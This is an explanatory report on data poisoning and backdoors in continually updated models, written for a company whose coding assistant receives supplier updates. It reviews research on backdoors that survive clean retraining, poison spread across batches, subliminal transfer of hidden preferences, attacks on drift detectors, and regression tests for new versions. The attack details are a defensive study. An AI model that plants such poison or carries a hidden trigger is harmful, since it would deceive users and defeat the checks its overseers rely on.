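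Clean data can make a backdoor more effective. In an experiment described in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model learned to answer in German when a prompt began with a particular name. With 30,000 training examples in total, the backdoor worked best when 30% of them were poisoned, succeeding in 58.7% of cases. It did not work at all when every example was poisoned. An engineer who trains a test model only on the suspect examples from a batch may therefore see nothing wrong and mistakenly return them to the training data.

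Graf and colleagues estimate how many website comments reach a training set. They calculate from this that an attacker would have to post on hundreds of thousands of pages to get even 250 documents into a dataset, which they consider possible with automated posting.

In continual learning, an attacker may not need to put all the poisoned documents in one batch. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents through a long training run, and how often they appeared made little difference. If the same holds across separate updates, 25 documents a week would add up to 250 in ten weeks, and no single week would look unusual. But nobody in these studies tested that, and the model might forget some of the earlier documents. A cautious supplier would still count suspicious examples from the same source across all batches.

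### Backdoors that fade and backdoors that last

Later training on clean data weakens many backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the triggers gradually became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the earlier training, but because the team tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which ones produce longer-lasting backdoors. Earlier research on larger changes in training is also inconclusive. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived the training that turns a model into an assistant, and another in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

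In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three standard backdoors in an image classifier while it learned the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, then trained it on the other four with clean data. Averaged over the five tasks, the backdoors still worked 73% to 75% of the time. They did not always last, though. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog, the model stopped reacting to the trigger after two or three further tasks and based its answer on the dog's face again.

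The team then placed a backdoor in the parts of the network that change least as the model learns new tasks. They poisoned 5% of the first task's images and left all later training clean. Across 36 combinations of dataset, network and continual-learning method, this backdoor's success rate averaged about 90%, and the lowest was 82%. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks in turn, it still worked 85% of the time on the last task.

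This attacker has to control how the model trains on one task, which requires the kind of access a supplier has. An attacker could plant the standard backdoors, which faded, with poisoned data alone.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, ran a similar test on three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model had a backdoor that made it refuse to answer when the trigger appeared in a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The team first fine-tuned the models on clean examples of that same task, which should give the best chance of removing the backdoor. Next they fine-tuned them on programming and mathematics, with some clean examples of the original task replayed. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model show how much backdoors can differ:

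| Type of backdoor | At the start | After clean training on the same task | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Standard, made stronger at the start | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Edited directly into the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cui and colleagues put the loss of effect for common backdoors at 50% to 70%, but their detailed results vary more. The standard backdoor disappeared after the first round in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but still worked 70% of the time in the smallest model. The backdoor designed to last kept at least 99% of its effect in all three models. The one edited into the weights was never reliable, but it lost little or no effect in the two larger models, so a backdoor can survive without being designed to last.

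Backdoors did not always fade steadily either. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the strengthened standard backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4% after the first round of clean training, then rose to 17% after the second. An engineer who tested the model only after the first round would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean training data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly correct the hidden behaviour. The behaviour weakens only if learning something else happens to change the weights it depends on.

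Suppose that a backdoor works whenever two weights add up to more than 1, and that they are now 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4. The next update can affect it in several ways:

- If learning the new material lowers the first weight by 0.5, the total falls to 0.9 and the backdoor stops working.
- If it raises the first weight by 0.3, the total is 1.7 and the backdoor is further from failing than before.
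- If the new material does not involve either weight, the total stays at 1.4.
- If a penalty against forgetting limits the decrease to 0.2, the total is 1.2 and the backdoor survives.

Real backdoors depend on many weights, but the experiments are consistent with this explanation. Guo and colleagues found that different tasks rely on mostly different neurons, with at most 6.4% in common. After four more tasks, the neurons most important to the first task had changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random. A backdoor in the stable neurons lasted, while one in random neurons began to fail at the second task.

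Cui and colleagues designed a backdoor to last, and it resembles the case in which clean training pushes the weights in a compatible direction. They compared the direction in which the clean task pushed the weights with the direction that would strengthen the backdoor, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The agreement was 0.20 for a standard backdoor, whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training, and 0.60 for the lasting one, whose success rate stayed at 100%. Closer agreement is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the difference. Both figures are above zero, so on the simplest reading clean training should have strengthened both backdoors slightly. The measurement also covers only one layer of the model, and the directions can change as training proceeds.

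Methods that prevent forgetting can therefore preserve a backdoor along with the model's legitimate skills. Cui and colleagues tested this with the lasting backdoor in their largest model. When they trained the model on programming and mathematics without replay, accuracy on the original task fell to 81%, and the backdoor's success fell to 67%. Replaying clean examples of the original task raised accuracy to 88% and the backdoor's success to 100%. Freezing some of the weights also kept the backdoor's success at 100%, with 95% accuracy on the original task, but the model then learned very little programming.

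The replayed examples in that test contained no poison. Replaying clean data can therefore have opposite effects depending on when the attack happened. It protected Pawlak and colleagues' model from a poisoned batch that arrived later, but it helped Cui and colleagues' model keep a backdoor it already had. However, standard backdoors faded even when clean examples were replayed.

The evidence about regularisation is weaker. Lin and colleagues argue that a penalty on changing important weights will also protect a backdoor that uses them, and the same reasoning applies to frozen modules. Guo and colleagues found that weights moved less under regularisation than under replay (3.93 for one regularisation method and 9.52 for one replay method, on their measure). But their lasting backdoor worked about 90% of the time with both kinds of method, so the experiment does not show that regularisation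 preserves backdoors better. When Pawlak and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, a poisoned batch did less harm to later tasks (a 7.4% drop instead of 12.6%) but more harm to earlier ones (7.1% instead of 3.1%).

### Waiting for the next update

Suppose the company with the coding assistant learns that one of last month's batches was poisoned. The supplier has sent four clean updates since then, and its engineers suggest that these have probably removed the effects of the poisoned batch.

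A backdoor may fade with later training, especially if the attacker could only add data and did not plan for that training. But the company can't tell whether a backdoor in its model will fade, and the attackers with the most access can plant the kind that lasts. It also can't measure the fading unless it knows the trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal.

Partial fading offers little protection. If a trigger now works 29% of the time, an attacker who can try it on five separate requests has about an 82% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The supplier may also still be taking data from the source of the poison, and may still have harmful examples from the bad batch in its replay store.

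The engineers' hope that later updates will remove the backdoor is less realistic because the supplier is good at continual learning. The company pays for updates that add new knowledge and leave everything else in the assistant unchanged, including the backdoor. Updates that caused heavy forgetting would be more likely to remove it, but they would also damage the assistant.

Guo and colleagues warn that some hidden behaviour appears only after the adopter fine-tunes the model on clean data. A model that passed every check on delivery may therefore need checking again after fine-tuning.

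The company should therefore assume that the backdoor is still there until someone shows otherwise. Until then, the safer choice is to go back to a version from before the poisoned batch, which is possible only if the company or its supplier kept one.

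## Telling an attack from ordinary change in new data

A supplier that catches a poisoned batch before training on it doesn't have to repair the model afterwards. Suppliers can check whether new data differs from earlier data, but a difference alone doesn't show that somebody attacked. Legitimate data also changes over time, which is why suppliers use continual learning.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of drift-detection methods, distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the right answers. If universities start teaching a programming language, the coding assistant will get more beginners' questions about it, but the right answers will stay the same. If a library renames a function, the right answer to an old question changes. Poisoned data can look just like the second kind of change. Suppose this week's batch contains 300 answers telling programmers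 to switch from one encryption function to another. They may reflect a new security recommendation, or somebody may have written them to promote a weak method, and the text could be nearly the same in either case.

How fast the data changes is not a reliable clue either. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, a company's summary of the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, relays a rule of thumb that gradual shifts are usually drift, while abrupt changes can signal poisoning. But the survey lists abrupt drift as an ordinary kind, and a major library release can change the code on the web within days. An attacker can also work slowly, for example by adding 25 documents a week.

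*Online AutoML* (2026) supports this doubt with experiments on poisoning attacks against models that protect networks of connected devices. A standard drift detector that watched the models' predictions sometimes raised an alarm at the time of an attack, but nearly all of its alarms came at other times.

A supplier that only monitors performance for drift may also miss an attack, because many attacks leave a model's ordinary test results unchanged (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*).

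### Screening a new batch

Before training on a batch, the supplier can hold it back and save a fixed copy, so that it trains on exactly the data it checked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, to sign it digitally when they take it in, and not to store anything suspicious. Waiting also gives other people time to notice a problem, which is why Carlini and colleagues proposed a one-day delay for Wikipedia snapshots. But a supplier that retrains every five hours would fall almost five versions behind if it held each batch for a day.

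The next step is to search for outliers. A program represents each example as numbers, as in Lin and colleagues' defence, but flags examples that are far from the rest instead of an unusually tight group. This catches crude tampering. However, it also flags the first questions about a new library, and it misses poisoned answers that resemble ordinary ones.

The supplier should also look for duplicates, because an example that appears 200 times can have far more influence than one that appears once. Harmless duplicates are common in code, since programmers copy from one another. The supplier can keep one copy and delete the rest without working out why they are there, because deleting harmless duplicates usually does little damage. Exact copies are easy to find, but if an attacker rewords each one, the supplier has to search for examples with similar meanings.

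These searches don't show how the data affects a model. To find that out, the supplier can train two trial copies of the previous version, one on the whole batch and one on the batch without the suspect examples. It then tests both on questions whose answers it knows from a trusted source. Both copies have learned from the same ordinary new data, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the suspect examples.

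For example, suppose the copy trained on the whole batch recommends the weak encryption function in answer to 90 of 1,000 trusted questions, and the copy trained without the 300 suspicious answers does so for 10. Results vary by chance between training runs, so the supplier repeats the second run with the examples in a different order and gets 14. The two runs without the suspicious answers differ by only 4, so a difference of about 80 is hard to explain by chance.

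The result still depends on the trusted answers being up to date. If the official recommendation has changed, the test will count correct new advice as an error. Someone has to check the recommendation at its source, because nobody can tell which function is safer just by comparing the two copies.

Trial training has other limits:

- The trusted questions are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so the copies may answer alike even if one has a backdoor.
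- The supplier has to know which examples to leave out. With 20 data sources and no particular suspicion, it would need 20 extra training runs to leave out each source in turn.
- If two sources contain the same poison, leaving out either one may change little, because the other can be enough to plant the behaviour.

### Comparing copies without a suspect

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) describes a method related to trial training that doesn't require identifying a suspicious contribution first. It is for a language model that many people's devices train together. The system trains several copies of the model, each on contributions from a different random group of devices, and raises an alarm if one copy diverges from the others.

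They prove that poisoning widens the expected gap between copies. In a simplified version with a single weight and equal random variation among honest and malicious contributors, the expected squared gap is proportional to

v + p(1 − p)b²

where v is the ordinary variation between contributions, p is the share of malicious contributors, and b is how far they push the weight. Suppose that v is 1 and a tenth of the contributors are malicious. If they push by 5, the result is 1 + 0.09 × 25 = 3.25, more than three times the normal value. If they push by 1, it is 1.09, which would be hard to notice. And if every contributor is malicious, p(1 − p) is zero and the copies agree as well as they did before the attack. The method therefore suits data from many independent people, such as users' ratings, and would be of little use against a malicious supplier.

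The formula also applies to honest contributors who differ from the rest. If a tenth of the coding assistant's users start working in a new programming language, their ratings could widen the gap by the same amount. Behfar and Mortier found that their method detected poisoning earlier and more reliably than the existing methods they compared it with. But they simulated up to 100 devices on one workstation, using a small model and short, hand-picked sentence openings, so real differences between users could be a harder test.

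### A statistical test for poisoned data

Esfandiari and colleagues turned the comparison between a clean model and a suspect one into a statistical test, which requires a dataset known to be clean. They train one model on that dataset and another on the suspect dataset, then give both models the same item.

For each possible label, the test computes how unusual the item would be if that label were right. The result is a p-value between 0 and 1, and a low one means that few known examples are as unusual. The test keeps every label whose p-value is above a threshold, such as 0.05. If the two models have no remaining label in common, the test flags the item as poisoned.

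Suppose that the item is a picture of a dog with a trigger in the corner:

| Label | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on suspect data | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Frog | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the clean model keeps only "dog" and the suspect model keeps only "frog", so the test flags the picture. Without the trigger, both models would keep "dog" and the test would pass the picture. The test doesn't require the models to be certain, because each may keep several labels.

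The proof behind the test has two parts. The first is that if two datasets are clean and independent, and the order of the examples in each carries no information, the chance that the models have no label in common is at most 1 − (1 − 0.05)², or 9.75%. The second is that an effective attack regularly leaves the models with no label in common. This follows almost directly from the definition, because Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective when the poisoned model accepts only the attacker's label and the clean model rejects that label. The second part is still useful because it holds regardless of how the attacker chose the poison or how much computing power they had.

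The team measured the error rates on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of traffic signs, using 500 pictures with the trigger and 500 without it. With a threshold of 0.05, the results were:

| Pictures | Share of training data poisoned | How often the trigger worked | Poisoned pictures missed | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
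| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test missed nearly all the poisoned pictures when the attack hardly worked, but those misses do little harm. The fifth row is more worrying, because the trigger worked 88% of the time and the test missed more than a quarter of the poisoned pictures. The test also did fairly well against a subtler attack, which slightly alters a few training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered picture. That attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of cases, with a false positive rate of 3%.

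These false positive rates come from an experiment without drift. The suspect dataset was a copy of the clean one with poison added, so only the poison could make the two models disagree. In continual learning, the clean data is older than the new batch. If a library has renamed a function, a model trained on last month's data will reject the new name, and one trained on this week's data may accept only the new name. The test would flag a correct answer that uses the new name because the models disagree about it, as they do about a poisoned one.

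The proof also covers only data with a fixed list of labels, so it does not extend to a coding assistant that writes free text. Esfandiari and colleagues say it is an open question how much clean data the test needs. Even at a false positive rate of 1.6%, a batch of 200,000 harmless examples would produce 3,200 false alarms. A supplier could delete that many examples but could not practically investigate them, and deleting them might remove much of what was new in the batch.

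### Attacks on drift detectors

Malware changes constantly, so a program that recognises it soon becomes outdated. Some systems therefore use a drift detector to pick out the files that differ most from the training data, and human analysts inspect those.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get past both a malware classifier and a drift detector. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the original training data but did not have full access to the models. Analysts could inspect 500 files from a month's collection, which was 6,212 Windows files in one dataset and 4,103 Android apps in the other. To succeed, a malicious file had to be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

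Altered Windows malware succeeded against the classifier alone 78% to 79% of the time with the smallest changes tested, and 96% to 100% with the largest. CADE, a detector used alongside the classifier, measures a file's distance from the centre of the known harmless files. It sometimes stopped more attacks as the changes grew, because heavily altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data.

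The other detector, Transcendent, can measure distance from the line that separates harmless files from malicious ones. If this line is at 0, the centre of the harmless files is at 3, and an altered file is at 10, CADE classes the file as unusual because it is 7 units from the centre. Transcendent classes it as typical because it is 10 units on the harmless side. In the experiments, some large changes that made files look unusual by CADE's measure worked better against Transcendent. A supplier therefore can't assume that a drift detector will detect an attack just because the attack changes the data a lot.

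Drift detectors can also help poison enter the training data. In the systems that Yang and colleagues modelled, the developer retrains on the files that the detector ranks as most unusual. If an attacker submits harmless but unusual files that carry a chosen pattern, the detector may select them. Analysts then correctly label them as harmless, and the model can learn to associate the pattern with harmless files. With only 100 such files in the Windows training data, the retrained classifier accepted 87% to 100% of malware that carried the pattern.

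Those figures are for the classifier alone. When an attack also had to get past the retrained detector, adding more poisoned files sometimes made it less successful. Several detectors used a network that learns to compress files and reconstruct them. Given more poisoned files to distinguish from ordinary harmless ones, this network placed the two groups further apart, so malware with the same pattern as the poisoned files also looked unusual. Every file added for retraining was poisoned, an advantage that a real attacker might not have.

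The coding assistant's supplier would face a similar risk if it chose new training examples for their novelty. It makes sense to train on what the model doesn't yet know, but an attacker could then get material selected simply by making it unusual.

### Harmless-looking text from another model

Reading every example would not catch all harmful data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers told a language model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a second model on the rest. After this training, the second model was more likely to say that its favourite animal was a cat. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

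A reviewer would have found nothing about cats in the numbers. The preference seems to be passed on through slight differences in which digits the first model chooses. Nief and colleagues cite work showing that the effect disappeared when researchers left out of training the places where the two models would have chosen differently.

But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 number lists at a time. They trained adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make. In one experiment, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving copy, the figure was 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32, but 1.0% with rank 2 and 10.3% with rank 512. Training all the weights without an adapter removed the effect.

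The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. When researchers trained the rank-32 adapter with Qwen's standard prompt and tested it with an empty one, the model mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Some animals, such as dolphins, showed no effect at any rank, and one of the model families they tested showed none.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker who doesn't control how the supplier trains its model. But the original experiment also worked reliably on OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related effect that passed between different families of models and survived 11 defences that clean or filter the data. They therefore advise suppliers to audit the trained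 model as well.

The supplier should at least record which model wrote any generated training text. Continual learning can make such text part of every update, because some suppliers generate their replay examples with the previous version of the same model. If that version had a hidden preference, the examples might help preserve it even if they never mentioned the preference, although none of these experiments tested that.

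### When no guarantee is possible

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied mathematically whether a model can recover from poisoned batches if each batch can move its weights only so far. They analyse attacks that make a model worse in general, not backdoors. Their model learns with regularisation, and its weights after batch t are

wₜ = the w that minimises [average error on batch t] + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖² (weighted by Hₜ)

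The first part rewards weights that fit the new batch, and the second is the usual penalty for moving away from the previous weights, wₜ₋₁. The matrix Hₜ sets how strong the penalty is in each direction the weights can move. A very large Hₜ freezes the model, while an Hₜ of zero removes the penalty, so the model fits only the new batch.

In the simplest case, the model has a single weight and each batch has an optimum, the weight that would fit that batch best. The formula then becomes a weighted average:

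new weight = (1 − c) × batch optimum + c × old weight, where c = H / (1 + H)

With H = 1, the weight moves halfway from its old value to the batch's optimum, and with H = 9 it moves only a tenth of the way.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. It is unbounded if the permitted size of the poison grows at least as fast as the number of batches. It is shifted if it moves the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if its changes average out to zero.

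| How often | Size | Shifts the data? | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the model reaches the right weights |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | The model can reach them if it detects and rejects bad updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | The model can reach them, and a suitable penalty speeds this up |

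An example with one weight explains the first row. Suppose the right weight is 10 and an attacker shifts every batch by 3, so each batch's optimum is 13. A model that starts at 0 and moves halfway to the optimum with each batch goes to 6.5, 9.75, 11.375 and eventually 13. A stricter penalty slows this down but does not change where it ends. A penalty strict enough to keep the model away from 13 permanently would also stop it from correcting its original error.

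The model would receive the same batches if nobody had attacked and the right weight were 13. No rule that uses only those batches can be correct in both cases. This is a mathematical form of the problem with the 300 answers about encryption.

Attacks that average out to zero fail for a different reason. A model can cancel random errors by averaging over many batches. But averaging over 100 batches reduces the variance of the errors by a factor of 100 at most. If each poisoned batch adds a variance of 100, a variance of 1 remains. With 10,000 batches that each add a variance of 10,000, the remaining variance is still 1. An attacker who can keep increasing the noise can therefore prevent the error from reaching zero.

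The theorem shows that a guarantee is impossible in the worst case, not that every such attack succeeds. In the proof, the attacker poisons every batch. The theorem covers only models that rely on the regularised update, and it doesn't account for trusted test questions. A supplier who has such questions could notice that a weight of 13 gives wrong answers, if the trusted answers were still correct.

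### An attack or its repair

When attacks are rare, one defence is to detect and reject the poisoned batches. However, both poisoned and clean batches can cause large changes in the weights. After an attack has moved the weights far from where they should be, the next clean batch will also change them a lot, because it pulls them back. A supplier that rejects every large change might therefore reject the batch that would repair the damage from an attack it had accepted.

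Hu and Duan address this with a score based on the last two weight changes. The full version uses matrices that describe how sensitive each batch's error is to each weight. In the case of one weight that moves halfway to each batch's optimum, it reduces to

score = |2 × latest change − previous change|

Suppose that the weight starts at 0 and four batches have optima of 0, 8, 0 and 0. Only the second is poisoned.

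| Batch | Batch optimum | New weight | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 (poisoned) | 8 | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The score is 8 at the attack and again just after it, then falls to 0 while the weight is still moving back. This happens because, in this simple case, the score always equals the gap between the optima of the last two batches. The effect of everything before them cancels out, so a long recovery from an old attack doesn't raise new alarms.

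A high score shows that two consecutive batches disagree, but not which one is poisoned. In the example, the score is 8 whether the poisoned batch comes first or second. Hu and Duan's algorithm therefore restores the version of the model from before both updates, so the supplier loses an honest batch whenever only one of the two is poisoned. However, Hu and Duan write that in their experiments the model went back only to the version before the latest batch.

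A legitimate but lasting change causes a harder problem. If the optima are 0, 8, 8 and 8 because a library has changed permanently, the weight goes to 0, 4, 6 and 7. The score is 8 at the second batch, as in the attack, and then falls to 0. If the algorithm reverses the update at the first alarm, it discards what the model should have learned. Waiting for another batch would distinguish a lasting change from a single bad batch, but not from an attack that poisons both batches. A slow attack might raise no alarm. If the optimum rises by 1 with each batch, the score stays at 1, which may be no higher than usual.

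The guarantee for rare attacks avoids this problem by assuming that the same weights are right for every batch, so any persistent disagreement between batches must come from noise or an attack. It also assumes a linear model and an attacker who can change only the labels. Under those conditions, and with enough information in the batches, the upper limit on the final error is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T is the total number of batches. The guarantee does not cover the coding assistant's supplier, which retrains because the right weights for its data change.

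### Experiments with rare and frequent attacks

Hu and Duan tested the score on two image datasets, each divided into 100 batches of 500 images. For CIFAR-100, they froze a large pretrained image model and trained only a final classification layer. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. The simulated attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 batches by shifting the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the system raised an alarm whenever the score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores.

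The score peaked at the attacks, and the method detected all of them in both experiments. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 looked normal, so an engineer watching only accuracy would have seen no sign of an attack. With the suspicious updates removed, accuracy was about as high as without any attack. The undefended models learned more slowly.

This is encouraging evidence that weight changes can reveal an attack that doesn't show up in accuracy. But Hu and Duan made their batches by randomly dividing one set of images, so every clean batch was a sample of the same data. The experiments therefore didn't test how often harmless drift would raise a false alarm. The attack was also crude, at least in the CIFAR-100 experiment, where it added the same large amount to every number that described an image.

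They also compared regularisation with a replay method that stored five or ten examples of each class. When attacks were rare, replay did better than regularisation that lacked the new defence. The stored clean examples kept the model from moving all the way in the attacker's direction, much as stored examples protected Pawlak and colleagues' model from a single poisoned batch.

When attacks were frequent, the result reversed, and replay did significantly worse than regularisation. In this test, the attacker added harmful noise to every CIFAR-100 batch, within a fixed limit and without shifting the data on average. Hu and Duan explain that the replay method had no penalty to limit how far the noise could move the weights. The stored examples may also have helped less because they came from batches that the attacker could poison. A supplier therefore needs some idea of how often attacks will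 happen before choosing between replay and regularisation on security grounds.

If every batch is poisoned, rejecting suspicious batches leaves the model nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead adjust the regularisation penalty before each update, making it stricter in the directions where noise would do the most damage, so that an attacker gains less by targeting the model's most sensitive features. Under attack, this gave higher accuracy than either standard regularisation or replay.

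It is unclear whether either defence would work for a large language model. The theory is mostly about linear models, and Hu and Duan leave large networks and replay to future work. For a model with p weights, the exact score requires storing about 3p² numbers, or three trillion for a model with only a million weights. Hu and Duan also describe approximations whose storage grows in proportion to p, but the one they used for the network trained from scratch ignores how the weights affect one another.

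The supplier would have to calculate the score, because this also requires the training data: the matrices depend on how the error on each batch changes with the weights. The company with the coding assistant could ask the supplier to report every alarm, which batches it discarded, and what evidence from outside the data led it to keep the rest.

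## Testing the behaviour of each new version

The company with the coding assistant can't screen training data that it never receives, but it can test what each new version does. These tests can catch a wrong answer whether it came from a malicious supplier, a poisoned web page or an honest mistake. The company can test an update before anyone uses it, then monitor it while a growing share of programmers try it.

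### Comparing two versions case by case

Before release, the company can use a private test set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers that it never shares with the supplier. Its engineers run the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose that an update is meant to add support for a new library, and that a test of 1,000 questions gives these results:

| Area | Questions | Old version right | New version right | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now |
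|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New library | 300 | 210 | 250 | 5 | 45 |
| Other programming | 600 | 510 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| Security | 100 | 90 | 60 | 32 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 810 | 57 | 57 |

Both versions average 81% accuracy because the gains on the new library cancel the losses elsewhere. However, accuracy on the security questions fell from 90% to 60%.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, which is 5.7% here and 32% for the security questions. Other researchers divide by only the cases that the old version got right, which gives 7.0% and 35.6%. Anyone who sets a limit has to state which rate it applies to.

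Ordinary updates cause many negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive versions of small open models. On 3,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 that Llama 3 had answered correctly, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because gains on about 259 others nearly offset the losses. On two programming tests, all five new versions scored higher on average, yet each failed 10% to 25% of the problems that its predecessor had solved. Minor updates are not necessarily safer, since *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the average gain is smaller.

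Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same Llama update on 2,000 questions from the same benchmark, asking each question ten times because a model's answers can vary. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The new version improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. After an update, Qwen improved in physics but got worse in law.

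Asking each question only once is less reliable. When Cacioli tested the Llama pair this way, with the randomness switched off, the test missed 42% of the questions on which accuracy had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. Three answers per question would have been enough for fairly stable results.

Continual learning has the same problem, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on malware detectors updated with successive three-month batches of apps. In one set of experiments, plain fine-tuning gave a negative flip rate of 3.2% on malware, and three of the five continual-learning methods had slightly higher rates. With a simpler type of detector, the rate exceeded 6%. These flips are dangerous because an attacker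 can reuse an old malicious app that the detector no longer catches.

Ghiani and colleagues reduced the flips by penalising the new model when its outputs differed from the old model's, most strictly on examples the old model had classified correctly. For one method, the flip rate fell from 3.4% to 1.2%, while the share of malware detected fell from 84% to 83%. On a second dataset, the same penalty lowered detection from 85% to 81%.

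Harmless updates cause so many flips that a company that rejected every update with a flip would probably never accept an update. It can instead set a strict limit on flips for security questions and a looser limit for other questions, then have an engineer read the flips that matter most, which in the example means reading 32 answers.

### Testing for security failures

General tests can miss a serious security failure. Hillel and colleagues' rating attack, for example, made a model write insecure code but hardly changed its general-knowledge score. The insecure behaviour needed no trigger, so a few ordinary coding tasks that require a secure connection would have exposed it. The company can write such tasks for every security rule it cares about and scan the generated code automatically.

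It should also save any hostile inputs that earlier versions handled safely and test each new version on them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an updated model can become vulnerable to manipulated inputs that the previous version resisted.

Backdoors are much harder to find this way. If a random prompt contains the trigger with probability p, the chance that at least one of n random prompts contains it is

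1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a trigger that occurs in one of a million prompts, 1,000 tests give

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

The company would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor's behaviour at least once. If the backdoor worked only 29% of the time, like one of the partly faded backdoors in Cui and colleagues' experiments, the company would need over ten million. It would also have to recognise the behaviour when it appeared.

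The attacker can choose a trigger phrase that nobody else would type. Then p is practically zero, and testing more ordinary prompts doesn't help. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) found that comparing two versions' output probabilities sometimes exposed a backdoor even without the trigger.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the company rejects any update that scores more than 0.5 points below the previous version. If every weekly update loses 0.1 points, all 52 pass, and after a year accuracy is 5.2 points lower. If the company also compares each update with the version it approved in January, the total loss exceeds the limit in the sixth week.

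A fixed early reference also makes the loss easier to measure. On a 1,000-question test with as many flips as in the earlier example, the choice of questions alone typically shifts the measured difference between two versions by about one point. This noise would hide a loss of 0.1 points but not one of 5.2 points. It also means that a 0.5-point limit on this test would reject about 30% of updates that had no real effect on average accuracy.

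Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for a diagnostic program whose accuracy was measured by how many ill patients it detected and how many healthy ones it cleared. Their approval rule let one measure fall by up to 5 points if the other improved. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the decline alternating between the two. Each version could be approved, but after two versions both measures were 1.25 points lower.

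In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved at first, then went through alternating periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the share of ill patients that the final approved version detected:

| What each new version had to be compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
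| Every approved version, with stricter statistics | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing a new version only with the first fails once the model has improved, because the new version can lose most of the gains and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version worked in both simulations, but good updates took longer to approve when models were improving quickly.

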